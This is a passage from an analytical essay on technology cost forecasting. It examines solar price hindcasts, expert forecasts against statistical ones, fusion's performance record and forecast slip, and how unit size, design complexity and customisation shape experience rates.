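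| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.16 to $1.27 | $0.35 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 | $0.065 |

The 2025 price was just inside the range. Under the forecast, the chance of a price that low or lower was about 5%, and it would have been about 1% with independent shocks. On the median path, modules would not have reached that price until 2038.

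Part of the drop is probably temporary. According to ITRPV, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year at the end of 2025, but makers shipped 706. IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025), from the IEA's solar research programme, describes prices since 2023 as unsustainably low and a threat to manufacturers everywhere. The price rose by about a cent in 2025 after the Chinese government intervened in the market. But overcapacity can't explain the whole miss, because even if a sustainable price were 50% higher, the forecast would have given a price that low only a 13% chance.

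The comparison also mixes the average selling prices that Farmer and Lafond used with ITRPV's year-end spot price. Long solar records generally have this problem. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), for example, joins three sources and uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onward.

Forecasts for solar electricity were more accurate than those for modules. With data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. The actual 2025 average was 4.4 cents, or about 3 cents in 2009 money. This comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the average is for new plants, mostly large ones, which produce electricity more cheaply than household roofs do.

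### Experts against the formulas

Farmer and Lafond's forecast looks better when compared with the other forecasts available. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them using the large energy and economy models that inform climate policy. On average, they projected that the cost would fall 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year.

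Those models often used Wright's law, but the teams had added limits to it, such as a minimum cost for solar. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such minimums and leave them out.

They ran their own hindcasts with Wright's law on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, and most of the later costs for the first three fell inside the 95% ranges. They had picked these technologies partly because their progress was strong and well documented, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works on technologies that disappoint.

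Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested experts against formulas more fairly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took six technologies for which researchers had run structured surveys of experts: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and the two main types of electrolyser. They then made forecasts from the same past dates with four statistical methods, some based on time and some on production, and compared both sets of forecasts with costs in 2019.

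The statistical ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The statistical medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Commission's research service. The experts seem to have been overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 were also narrower than the statistical ones.

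But the formulas were also too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecast was higher than the actual cost. For example, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the cost of electricity from onshore wind had recently fallen by 35–46% per doubling of experience, two to four times the long-term rate. The experts the lab had surveyed in 2015 did not expect this.

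These results don't show that forecasts are always too pessimistic. The forecasts went at most ten years ahead, and one wave of climate policy affected most of the technologies at once, so the six cases are closer to one or two independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, gave a similar caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States erred the other way, and were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

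### Where the odds mislead

The formula assumes that the drift stays the same. The hindcasts included several technologies whose drift changed, so the tested error range allows for ordinary breaks, but it can't allow for a limit that no past data has reached. Gambhir (2021) lists shortages of materials and fundamental limits on efficiency among the things that could stop a cost from falling as it used to. If the invented technology's drift went from −0.10 to −0.02 after five years, the median wait would be 49 years instead of 14, and nobody could have predicted the change from the first twenty years of data.

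A short record makes the drift unreliable. If the invented technology had five past changes instead of 20, the standard error of its drift would be 0.067, so a true drift of −0.03 would be compatible with the estimate of −0.10. The odds for year 20 would fall from 74% to about 65%. New technologies often have short records, which is why the electrolyser forecasts from Way and colleagues were the least accurate of their four. The error formula widens the range for a short record to reflect uncertainty about the drift and the shocks, but it omits uncertainty about which production to count. Atouife and Jenkins found that this choice can materially change an electrolyser forecast even at the same learning rate.

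Production can also stop growing, as may now be happening with solar. ITRPV counts 703 gigawatts of modules shipped in 2024 and 706 in 2025, for a total of 3,178 since the industry began. If shipments stayed at 706 a year, the next doubling would take 4.5 years and the one after that 9 years, compared with 2.2 years in the past. Over twenty years, Wright's law with the exponent from Lafond and colleagues would then predict a 47% fall in price, while Moore's law with their drift would predict 91%. Anyone who forecasts with either law is therefore also forecasting production.

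Finally, a curve fitted to one technology contains no information about its threshold. If the threshold is a competitor's cost, the forecaster should fit a curve to that cost too, subtract one drift from the other and add the two variances. Suppose the invented technology's rival also gets cheaper, with a drift of −0.03 and a volatility of 0.10. The gap then closes at 0.07 a year instead of 0.10, the median wait rises from 14 years to 20, and the odds for year 20 drop from 74% to about 50%.

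## Judging a technology that has not yet been sold: fusion

Fusion has no price history, but it has a performance curve. Since the 1950s, physicists have measured how close their experiments come to a useful reaction, and Wurzel and Hsu (2025) gathered the published results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. For a quarter of a century, the best result doubled faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Anyone who had extended that curve in 1995 would have expected fusion to reach, by about 2000, the performance that today's largest projects are still aiming for.

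### The triple product and scientific gain

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so enough of them will fuse only if the fuel is several times hotter than the centre of the Sun. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei, and it loses heat quickly.

The triple product measures how well an experiment copes with this:

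triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the density in nuclei per cubic metre and T is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. The energy confinement time, τ (tau), is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out. A plasma with a confinement time of a tenth of a second can last for minutes if heaters keep replacing the heat it loses.

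The three quantities belong together because of a simple power balance. Fusion power grows with the square of density, since each nucleus needs another one to hit, and between about 10 and 20 keV it also grows with roughly the square of temperature. In a given volume it is therefore proportional to n²T². The heat in the plasma is proportional to nT, so it leaks away at a rate proportional to nT/τ. Dividing the power produced by the power lost gives

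n²T² ÷ (nT/τ) = nTτ

Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma. A gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven. Laser experiments squeeze a small fuel target for less than a billionth of a second, so researchers instead divide the fusion energy released by the laser energy that went in.

The triple product predicts gain only within a limited temperature range. Above about 30 keV, raising the temperature still increases the triple product but not the gain. Wurzel and Hsu warn that density and confinement time can substitute for each other, but temperature cannot substitute for either.

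### Fifteen doublings in 26 years

Most of the record comes from tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. The table lists the main steps in the tokamak record, based on Wurzel and Hsu's data.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Years per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
| 1972 | ST | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.8 |
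| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 9 |

The triple product rose by a factor of about 39,500 from the first row to the last. That is 15.3 doublings in 26 years, or one every 1.7 years, compared with one every two years for transistors under Moore's law. The exponential rate is 0.41 a year, higher than the 0.33 that Magee's group measured for electronic computation.

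The doublings slowed over time, which the average does not show. Ten of the 15 came in the first nine years, and the other five took 17 years. A forecaster in 1995 who looked at the individual steps, not just the first and last points, would have seen progress slowing before it stopped.

It also helps to look at the three factors of the triple product separately. Between T-3 and the TFTR record, temperature rose 143-fold, confinement time 93-fold and density only threefold. Temperature contributed the most, but raising it further would not have helped, because TFTR's 43 keV was already above the useful range. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is designed to run at about 20 keV. Its projected triple product is about nine times the TFTR record, but its density times confinement time has to be 20 times higher, so the triple product made the remaining gap look about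 half as large as it was.

### After the record

In Wurzel and Hsu's data, no tokamak has beaten the TFTR result, which their table dates to February 1995 and their text to 1996. *Global Fusion Energy Trends*, a report from the EU agency Fusion for Energy, credits the record to the Japanese tokamak JT-60U. The two sources probably disagree because laboratories define confinement time differently, and Wurzel and Hsu convert the Japanese figures to the TFTR method. Either way, the record dates from the 1990s, and both machines have closed.

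JET, a European machine in England, achieved the highest gain of any tokamak in October 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63. Its triple product then was about 40% below the TFTR record. The TFTR shot that set that record had a gain of only 0.16 because its plasma was too hot and too thin. JET ran on deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023 and produced more total energy than any tokamak before it, but at gains of 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators were testing long pulses for ITER, not trying to beat the 1997 gain.

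A fit to record-breaking values alone, like the one Magee's group made, would miss this plateau and keep its slope of 0.41.

Laser fusion then overtook the tokamaks. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) had a gain of 0.01 in 2013 and only 0.09 by February 2021. Six months later it reached 0.69. In December 2022 it passed breakeven with a gain of 1.51, and in April 2025 it reached 4.13, when 2.1 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy.

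A forecaster tracking the triple product would have had little warning of NIF's jump in gain. NIF's highest triple product came from a 2017 shot with a gain of 0.03. The August 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product and a gain more than 20 times higher. Its fuel was at 10.9 keV, compared with 4.5 keV in the 2017 shot, and was hot enough for the reaction to heat the surrounding fuel and spread. Above that point the triple product tends to fall as gain rises, because burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product series at the August 2021 shot and track gain after that.

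Between December 2022 and April 2025, NIF's record gain doubled about every 1.6 years. That is similar to the old tokamak pace, but it is based on a few shots whose gains varied widely. The October 2023 shot had a gain of 1.26, lower than the first success, and the November 2024 shot had a gain of 1.86.

### Why the curve did not bring power plants

Scientific gain counts energy at the fuel, and a power plant has to count it at the grid connection. Suppose the heaters turn a fraction a of their electricity into heat in the plasma, and the turbines turn a fraction b of the plant's heat into electricity. For each unit of heat that goes into the plasma, the plant uses 1/a units of electricity and generates b × (Q + 1). It breaks even when

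Q = 1/(a × b) − 1

If a plant's heaters and turbines are each 40% efficient, it needs a gain of 5.25 just to run the heaters, before powering pumps, magnets or cooling. NIF's lasers, built for research rather than efficiency, draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about 2. A plant with those lasers and 40% efficient turbines would need a gain of about 350, some 85 times the 2025 record. With 10% efficient lasers, it would need a gain of 24, about six times the record. Laser efficiency therefore matters as much as gain, but plots of gain don't include it.

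A plant also has to run for long periods. The longest tokamak pulse, at WEST in France in February 2025, lasted 1,337 seconds, but at a much lower triple product than the machines of the 1990s briefly reached. Fusion for Energy finds that no operating machine combines high performance with the duration that a plant would need. WEST's pulse is also far shorter than the 25 million seconds that a plant runs in a year if it is available 80% of the time. The equivalent problem for lasers is how often they can fire. At 8.6 megajoules a shot, NIF would have to fire 116 times a second to produce 1,000 megawatts of heat, but its record shots have come months apart.

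A fusion plant that burns tritium would also have to make it, because tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and almost none exists in nature. The plant would surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so the lining also needs a material that multiplies neutrons if the plant is to replace all the tritium it burns. Neutrons also damage the walls. Other fuels need less tritium or none, but they need much higher temperatures, which is a harder requirement to meet.

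*Is Fusion Too Late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from an MIT energy centre, modelled Europe's energy system up to 2100 with and without fusion. Fusion contributed notably if plants cost less than about $4,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2020 money. In the high-cost scenario, it made up less than 1% of capacity at the end of the century. How quickly plants might become cheaper depends on their size and complexity.

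Finally, progress along the old curve depended mostly on larger machines. Heat escapes through the surface of a plasma, so a bigger one holds its heat longer. T-3 had a confinement time of 0.003 seconds, PLT had 0.04 and TFTR had 0.28. ITER's designers project 3.7 seconds, in a ring-shaped plasma with a radius of 6.2 metres, measured to the middle of the tube. Larger machines cost more and take longer to build, which is one reason the gaps between record-holders in the table get longer. In the early 1970s a new record-holder arrived about every two years, but the next one will have taken more than thirty.

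Stronger magnets offer a way to make progress without building larger machines. Alcator A took the record from PLT in 1978, although it was much smaller, because its magnetic field was strong enough to hold a far denser plasma. SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, has a field of 12.2 tesla, compared with ITER's 5.3. The plasma pressure a magnetic field can contain grows with the square of its strength, so SPARC's projected triple product is close to ITER's, even though its plasma has about a fortieth of the volume. If the magnets perform as planned, progress will depend less on size, and the slow progress in the decades after 1978 will be a poor guide to the decades ahead.

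### One curve for each threshold

Every binding threshold needs its own curve. A threshold is binding if the technology does not yet meet it and cannot arrive without meeting it. The triple product was binding in 1970 and still is for tokamaks, but it was never the only binding threshold.

| Threshold | Best result so far | What a power plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triple product | 7.9 × 10²⁰ in a tokamak (1995) | Roughly 6 to 7 × 10²¹, for a gain of 10 |
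| Scientific gain | 4.13 with lasers (2025), 0.63 in a tokamak (1997) | Above 5 with efficient heaters, about 350 with NIF's lasers |
| Duration | 1,337 seconds at low performance (2025) | Months of nearly continuous running |
| Tritium | No machine has run on tritium it made itself | At least one new atom for each atom burned |
| Electricity | None sold | More than the plant uses |
| Cost | No plant to price | Probably under $4,000 per kilowatt |

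Only the top rows of the table have enough data for a curve. The bottom three have no data points, so the methods used for solar modules cannot produce odds for them. An analyst who estimates fusion's odds from the triple-product trend alone implicitly assumes that everything in the lower half of the table will be ready on time.

The number of thresholds matters even if each looks likely to be met. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three thresholds a 70% chance of being met by 2040. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 34%. They probably aren't independent, since they share funding and many of the same engineers, so the figure should lie between 34% and 70%. The technology arrives only when the last threshold is met, which will usually be later than the curve people happen to be watching suggests.

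### Forecast slip

With no curve for half the thresholds, another source of evidence is the record of predictions itself. If someone in year t says that fusion is Y years away, the predicted date is t + Y. Forecast slip is the number of years by which that date moves back per calendar year:

slip = 1 + (yearly change in Y)

If Y falls by one each year, the date holds and the slip is 0. If Y never changes, the slip is 1, and the expected date moves back a year every year. A negative slip means that forecasters are bringing the date forward. If the slip stays at s, a technology said to be Y years away will take roughly Y/(1 − s) years to arrive. For a 20-year forecast, a slip of 0.5 makes the wait 40 years, a slip of 0.75 makes it 80, and with a slip of 1 the technology never arrives.

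Takeda and colleagues collected statements from 45 publications, from the mid-1980s to 2022, about how far away fusion was. They separated the first demonstration plant, which sends fusion power to the grid, from the first commercial plant, and fitted a straight line to each. The time remaining fell by 0.25 years per year for the demonstration plant and by 0.43 for the commercial one, so the slips are 0.75 and 0.57. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but its table and the next sentence have them the right way round.)

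On these numbers, fusion has slowly been getting closer, but neither slope is statistically significant. The p values are 0.21 and 0.17, so if there were no trend, chance would produce slopes at least this steep about one time in five or six. The 95% range for the slip, calculated from the published statistics, is about 0.35 to 1.15 for the demonstration plant and −0.05 to 1.2 for the commercial one. The commercial range includes both a date that holds still and one that recedes faster than time passes.

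Extending the lines also puts the plants in the wrong order. The line for the commercial plant reaches zero years remaining in about 2100, while the line for the demonstration plant, which should be built first, reaches zero in about 2105.

Takeda and colleagues preferred curved fits, which allow the trend in estimated time remaining to change direction. Both fits are statistically significant, with p values of 0.017 and 0.004. The estimated time remaining rises to a peak of 29 years in 2006 for the demonstration plant and 53 years in 2001 for the commercial plant, then falls. Their widely quoted figures for how far away fusion seemed in each decade are points on the demonstration curve, not averages of the estimates people gave. Converting these figures into dates shows how far the expected date slipped in each decade.

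| Year of forecast | Years away | Predicted date | Slip over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

Fusion looks like a technology that used to recede and has stopped. Its predicted date slipped by two years every year in the 1990s, which matches Turchi's recollection, and then held at 2040 for a decade.

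The early part of that story rests on a single document. Of the 23 forecasts for a demonstration plant, 22 date from 2000 or later. The other is from a 1989 Lawrence Livermore laboratory report, from which Takeda and colleagues quote the phrase that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The curve passes almost exactly through it. Without it, a straight line through the other 22 has a slope of −0.57, with a p value of about 0.02. The slip since 2000 is then about 0.43 (range roughly 0 to 0.9), and the line reaches zero in the mid-2050s.

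The curve is no use for extrapolation. It reaches zero in 2031, but extended backwards it also reaches zero in 1981, when no fusion plant was close to operating.

### Jokes counted as forecasts

A further weakness is that many of the entries are not predictions. Takeda and colleagues counted any sentence that put a number on the wait, including the old joke that fusion is always some number of years away. On a strict reading, 11 of the 26 figures for the commercial plant come from people repeating the joke. One of these is from a 2011 book, which they counted as predicting a 50-year wait even though, by their own description, its purpose was to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away.

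Takeda and colleagues defend including the jokes by arguing that writers can choose which version to quote, so the number reflects how the writer feels. This may be partly right, since the joke did change. The number was 50 years in every version from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 to 2020. But the joke's premise is that the date never moves, so it cannot be evidence of whether the date moved. Without the 11 jokes, the commercial slope changes from −0.43 to −0.60 and the slip from 0.57 to 0.40. The uncertainty range also widens, and now runs from well below 0 to about 1.4.

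Repeated forecasts cause trouble even among the serious entries. The 2005 and 2012 editions of one textbook both say that a plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years. The forecast date therefore moved seven years later in seven years, a slip of exactly 1, probably because nobody revised the page.

A better data set would follow the same forecasters over time, which ITER's schedules make possible. A 2020 entry in the table puts the first burning plasma, one that mostly heats itself, in 2035 at the earliest, which was ITER's plan at the time. ITER now plans to start high-performance operation in 2039. The date moved four years later while six years passed, a slip of about 0.7 years per year.

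My best reading of all this, if one number is wanted, is a slip of about 0.4 to 0.7 since 2000.

### Was it the money?

Fusion researchers answer the joke that fusion is always decades away by saying that their dates depended on funding that never came. They usually cite a 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which set out five levels of spending on magnetic fusion. At the highest level, a demonstration plant would be running by 1990, and at the next three by 1993, 1998 and 2005. The lowest level supported research without a commitment to build anything, and the planners warned that it might never lead to a practical plant.

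American spending on fusion, after inflation, peaked in the late 1970s and had fallen by more than half by the late 1990s. In 1997 the government closed the record-holding TFTR. The four optimistic dates were never tested because nobody funded the programs they assumed. Only the lowest funding path resembles what happened, and its forecast was correct.

That is a fair defence of the planners, but it explains only part of the plateau after 1995.

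- The slowdown came before the cuts had much effect. The triple product doubled every 11 months or so up to 1978 and every three years or so from then until 1991, the period when TFTR and JET were built and running on the budgets of fusion's best years.
- NIF had its money, because it serves weapons research, and its managers aimed to reach ignition by 2012. A year after that deadline its gain was 0.01, about a hundredth of what was needed. It passed 1 in December 2022, ten years late.
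- ITER has had money too. European contracts for it through Fusion for Energy come to more than €7 billion, and its date has moved back anyway.

Even if a lack of funding excuses a forecaster's missed date, someone in 1976 who wanted to know when fusion power would arrive still had to estimate the chance that Congress would pay for it, just as anyone who uses Wright's law has to forecast production. A date that holds only if funding triples is a poor guide to when fusion will arrive if funding rarely triples. Few of the statements that Takeda and colleagues collected mention a budget at all.

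The argument that fusion's dates slipped mainly for lack of money will soon get a better test, because the money has now arrived. Fusion for Energy counts about €20 billion of funding across China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US between 2022 and 2025, 78% of it public. If the argument is right, the dates that researchers and companies gave in those years should mostly hold.

### Fusion at the end of 2026

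SPARC is the next machine likely to move the tokamak record. In August 2026 the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building it, said it was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That month Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, said it would start operating "in coming months". The company argues that it has already dealt with the largest risk, the superconducting magnets. It has tested 13 of the main ones and found them nearly identical. The design allows a gain above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that and still reach a gain of 1. The formal goal is a gain above 2, in pulses of about 10 seconds.

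A fusion machine can take years after startup to reach its best performance. JET made its first plasma in 1983 and set its gain record in 1997. NIF began full experiments in 2009 and passed breakeven 13 years later. SPARC's operators will start with low-power plasmas and raise the power in steps. JET's operators chose to put off using tritium for years, so SPARC could well be faster, but a gain above 1 within months of starting would be unusual.

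CFS plans a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia, called ARC, that would supply the grid in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). In 2021 the company expected SPARC to run in 2025 and ARC to follow in the early 2030s. SPARC has since slipped by about two years, but ARC's date has not changed. That leaves less time to learn from SPARC before building ARC, so ARC's date will probably slip too.

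Helion, a company in Washington state that uses pulsed magnetic fields, has the nearest deadline. It agreed to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by 2028. In September 2026 it had more than 800 employees and needed its plant, Orion, working within two years to meet the contract (Stiffler, 2026, *With a headcount topping 800, Helion opens Seattle office*). The same week, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company was hedging on when it would sell electricity. A week later, its latest funding round had grown to $500 million despite the uncertainty over the Microsoft date (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

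Government programs mostly have later target dates than private companies. China's BEST tokamak should make its first plasma in late 2027 or early 2028 and aims for breakeven around 2030, but the Chinese plan has commercial fusion power only by 2050. ITER should start operating in 2034. Most of the private pilot plants have dates between 2033 and 2040, and Fusion for Energy points out that many of these are developers' targets that no outsider has checked. Of the 83 machines it counts in the five regions, 41 exist only as plans. Companies that use their dates to raise money have a reason to choose early ones, so a 20-year difference between CFS and the Chinese state is not surprising. The earlier dates are still useful because we can soon check whether fusion has stopped falling behind schedule.

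### The odds that investors imply

Money gives another reading of the odds. Spitzer and colleagues asked how likely success must seem to investors, given what they have put in. If fusion works, it saves Europe's energy system an amount V, and if it fails the investment is worth nothing. An investor who thinks success has probability p should be willing to pay p × V. Turning that round,

p = investment ÷ V

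For fusion plants that start in 2035, the estimated discounted investment is €42 billion. One central estimate of the savings is €253 billion, so fusion would need a 17% chance of success for the expected savings to cover the investment. If the plants turn out to be cheap, the savings approach €2 trillion and this break-even probability falls to about 2%. It is below 20% in most of the 2035 scenarios.

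For plants that start in 2050, the implied probability came close to 100% in many scenarios. Spitzer and colleagues take this to mean that investors expect success by 2050 at the latest. But discounting explains the high figure, because savings that begin so late are worth little today, and V shrinks towards the €76 billion of investment or below it. Once V is smaller than the investment, the ratio of investment to V is above 1 and is no longer a probability. The investment then does not pay off on those assumptions, however confident the investors are.

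The 17% is also unreliable because it counts Europe's whole saving as the investors' reward, when most of it would go to people who buy electricity. If investors expected to keep a quarter of the savings, the same €42 billion would imply a probability of 66%. Much of the money is also public, and governments fund fusion research partly for the science. Spitzer and colleagues caution that their figure measures sentiment, not technical feasibility. Spitzer is affiliated with Marvel Fusion, a laser-fusion company with an interest in the paper's conclusion that investment is low relative to the potential benefit.

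## Estimating how fast costs will fall from size, complexity and customisation

Any estimate of what the twentieth fusion plant will cost depends on an experience rate that nobody can yet fit. Forecasters usually borrow a rate from a technology that already has a sales record. In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Tobias Schmidt of ETH Zurich complains that most papers on direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air by machine, simply assume solar's experience rate of 20–25%. He argues that a capture plant will never be a small, mass-produced product like a solar module, so there is little reason to think it will get cheaper in the same way.

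Forecasters can choose better by starting from traits they can see before the first sale. Researchers have focused on the size of one unit, how tightly its parts depend on each other, and how much each unit has to differ from the last.

### Small units get cheaper faster

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) plots the experience rates of energy technologies against unit capacity, from about a milliwatt to about a thousand megawatts. Smaller units tended to have higher rates. Size accounted for 33% of the variation (p = 0.0007). These two figures imply a sample of about 31 technologies. The University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020) reports the same tendency among 41 energy technologies. *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, plots the same 41,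 so it adds no separate evidence.

A relationship of this strength shifts a forecast without narrowing it much. Suppose experience rates average 15% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a new technology's units are 1.5 standard deviations larger than average on a logarithmic scale. Its predicted rate drops by about 10 points, to 5%, but the standard deviation around that prediction is still about 10 points, so the true rate could easily be −5% or 15%.

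Some of the apparent learning in large technologies is only the effect of growth in size. A bigger power plant usually costs less per kilowatt, and because the standard experience curve counts cumulative megawatts, this saving looks like the result of experience. Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, removed the effect of size from each year's cost and then counted units instead of megawatts.

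Coal plants show how much unit size can affect cost. In Healey's data, the average unit grew from 14.5 megawatts in 1913 to 467 in 2000, while the cost per kilowatt fell by about 24%. By his middle estimate of the size effect, that growth alone should have cut the cost by about 41%, so without it the cost would have risen by about 28%. The average heat pump halved in size between 1983 and 2008, which should have raised the cost per kilowatt, but the cost fell by 49%.

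Wilson and colleagues repeated their comparison with size effects removed. The relationship was equally strong, though the sample shrank to about 15 technologies and the p value rose to 0.025. Small units therefore seem to have a real advantage, most likely because a manufacturer has millions of chances to improve while making a gigawatt of solar modules, but only one when building a gigawatt reactor.

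### Why linked parts slow improvement

Repetition helps only if a change has a fair chance of being an improvement. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, showed how that chance depends on the design. Their model technology has n parts, each with its own cost, and it improves by trial and error:

1. An engineer picks one part at random and redesigns it.
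2. The redesign disturbs d parts, counting the part itself, and each of them gets a new random cost.
3. If the new costs of those d parts add up to less than the old ones, the engineer keeps the change. Otherwise the old design stays.

In a simple example, every part costs 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a redesign gives each part it changes a new cost drawn uniformly at random from that scale. If the redesign changes one part, the new cost is lower one time in ten. If it changes two, their total cost falls only if the new costs add up to less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2² ÷ 2, or one in 50. In general, d random costs add up to less than S with probability S^d ÷ d!, as long as S is no more than 1.

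| Parts disturbed, d | Chance of success at 0.1 each | Chance at 0.05 each | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Experience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 4 times as many | 29% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 1,778 | 8 times as many | 21% |
| 5 | 1 in 3,840 | 1 in 122,880 | 32 times as many | 13% |

Halving every cost makes the next success 2^d times rarer. Each halving therefore takes 2^d times as many total attempts, so cost is proportional to attempts raised to the power −1/d. If attempts are proportional to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with ω = −1/d.

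The full model has a second parameter, γ (gamma), for how hard it is to improve a single part, and the exponent is then

ω = −1 / (γd)

The fitted ω is −0.380 for solar, which makes γd about 2.6, and −0.071 for wind turbines, which makes γd about 14. The model can't show how much of that difference comes from linked parts, because nobody has a way to measure γ separately. It explains why rates differ, but a forecaster can't use it to calculate the rate for a new technology.

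The total number of parts, n, does not appear in the exponent. Extra parts prolong the slow start of the curve but do not affect how fast costs fall after that, so a product with thousands of parts can still improve quickly if engineers can change each one without changing the others.

In a real design some parts have more links than others, and the slowest-improving part eventually determines how fast the total cost falls. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which the worst part improved as if d were 4 and the next worst as if it were 2. The worst part gradually became most of the cost. The long-run experience rate was 16%, compared with the 29% that the second-worst part alone would have allowed. The cost also fell erratically, with long flat stretches and sudden drops. For a design like this, ten years of flat cost may mean that progress has ended or only that the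 next improvement hasn't happened yet.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether interactions between parts slow improvement in 27 technologies. Engineers have mapped the links between parts for very few products, so Basnet and Magee searched the 100 most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words that tend to signal a conflict between parts, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words tended to have higher annual improvement rates, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rate and the inverse of the count (p = 0.002).

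That is respectable support, but the word count is a crude measure. MRI scanners had one of the lowest counts, although Basnet and Magee name an MRI machine, along with a jet engine and an aircraft, as an example of a complex product. The count may partly reflect how people in a field write patents.

### Complexity and customisation together

Schmidt and Abhishek Malhotra, of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, combined complexity with the need for customisation in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), a review of published experience rates. Each trait has three levels, which makes a grid of nine boxes. The review covers 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

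| Trait | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design complexity | Simple: solar modules, LED lamps | Design-intensive: cars, wind turbines | Complex: nuclear and combined-cycle gas plants |
| Need for customisation | Standardised: solar modules | Mass-customised: rooftop solar systems | Customised: insulating existing buildings, biomass plants |

Schmidt judges a technology's complexity by asking whether replacing one part means changing others, and whether the engineer knows how to change them. A phone will work with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades will eventually fall apart unless the rest of it changes too.

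Customisation slows learning because knowledge gained in one place only partly applies in the next. The design of a biomass plant depends on its fuel, so building one that burns straw gives builders only some of the knowledge they need to build one that burns wood chips. Malhotra and Schmidt expect the highest experience rates for products that are simple and standardised, and the lowest for those that are complex or highly customised.

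Published rates fit this order loosely. They range from 10% to 53% for rooftop solar, −3% to 32% for onshore wind, 0% to 24% for biomass plants and −38% to 6% for nuclear plants. These ranges overlap a great deal. Schmidt told Roberts that the grid can suggest whether a rate is nearer 10–12% or 20–25%, but not whether it is 12% or 15%.

He also thinks the grid leaves out how complicated a product is to manufacture. A stone axe is very simple and standardised, yet nobody expects axes to become dramatically cheaper, since making one takes about five steps. His then-unpublished research with Malhotra suggested that high experience rates require a simple product with a fairly complicated manufacturing process.

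### Solar modules and nuclear reactors

Solar modules fit that description. A module looks much the same in India, Switzerland and the United States, but making one takes hundreds of steps, each of which is a chance to save money. Manufacturers learned to slice silicon thinner, waste less of it and handle the fragile wafers faster. A factory can try a change on one day's output and, if it works, apply it to everything made afterwards. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that growth in factory size explains over a third of the fall in module costs from 2001 to 2012.

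A reactor builder who finds an improvement cannot use it until the next plant. Malhotra adds that engineers cannot predict much of a nuclear plant's behaviour from first principles, so they discover many problems only after building it.

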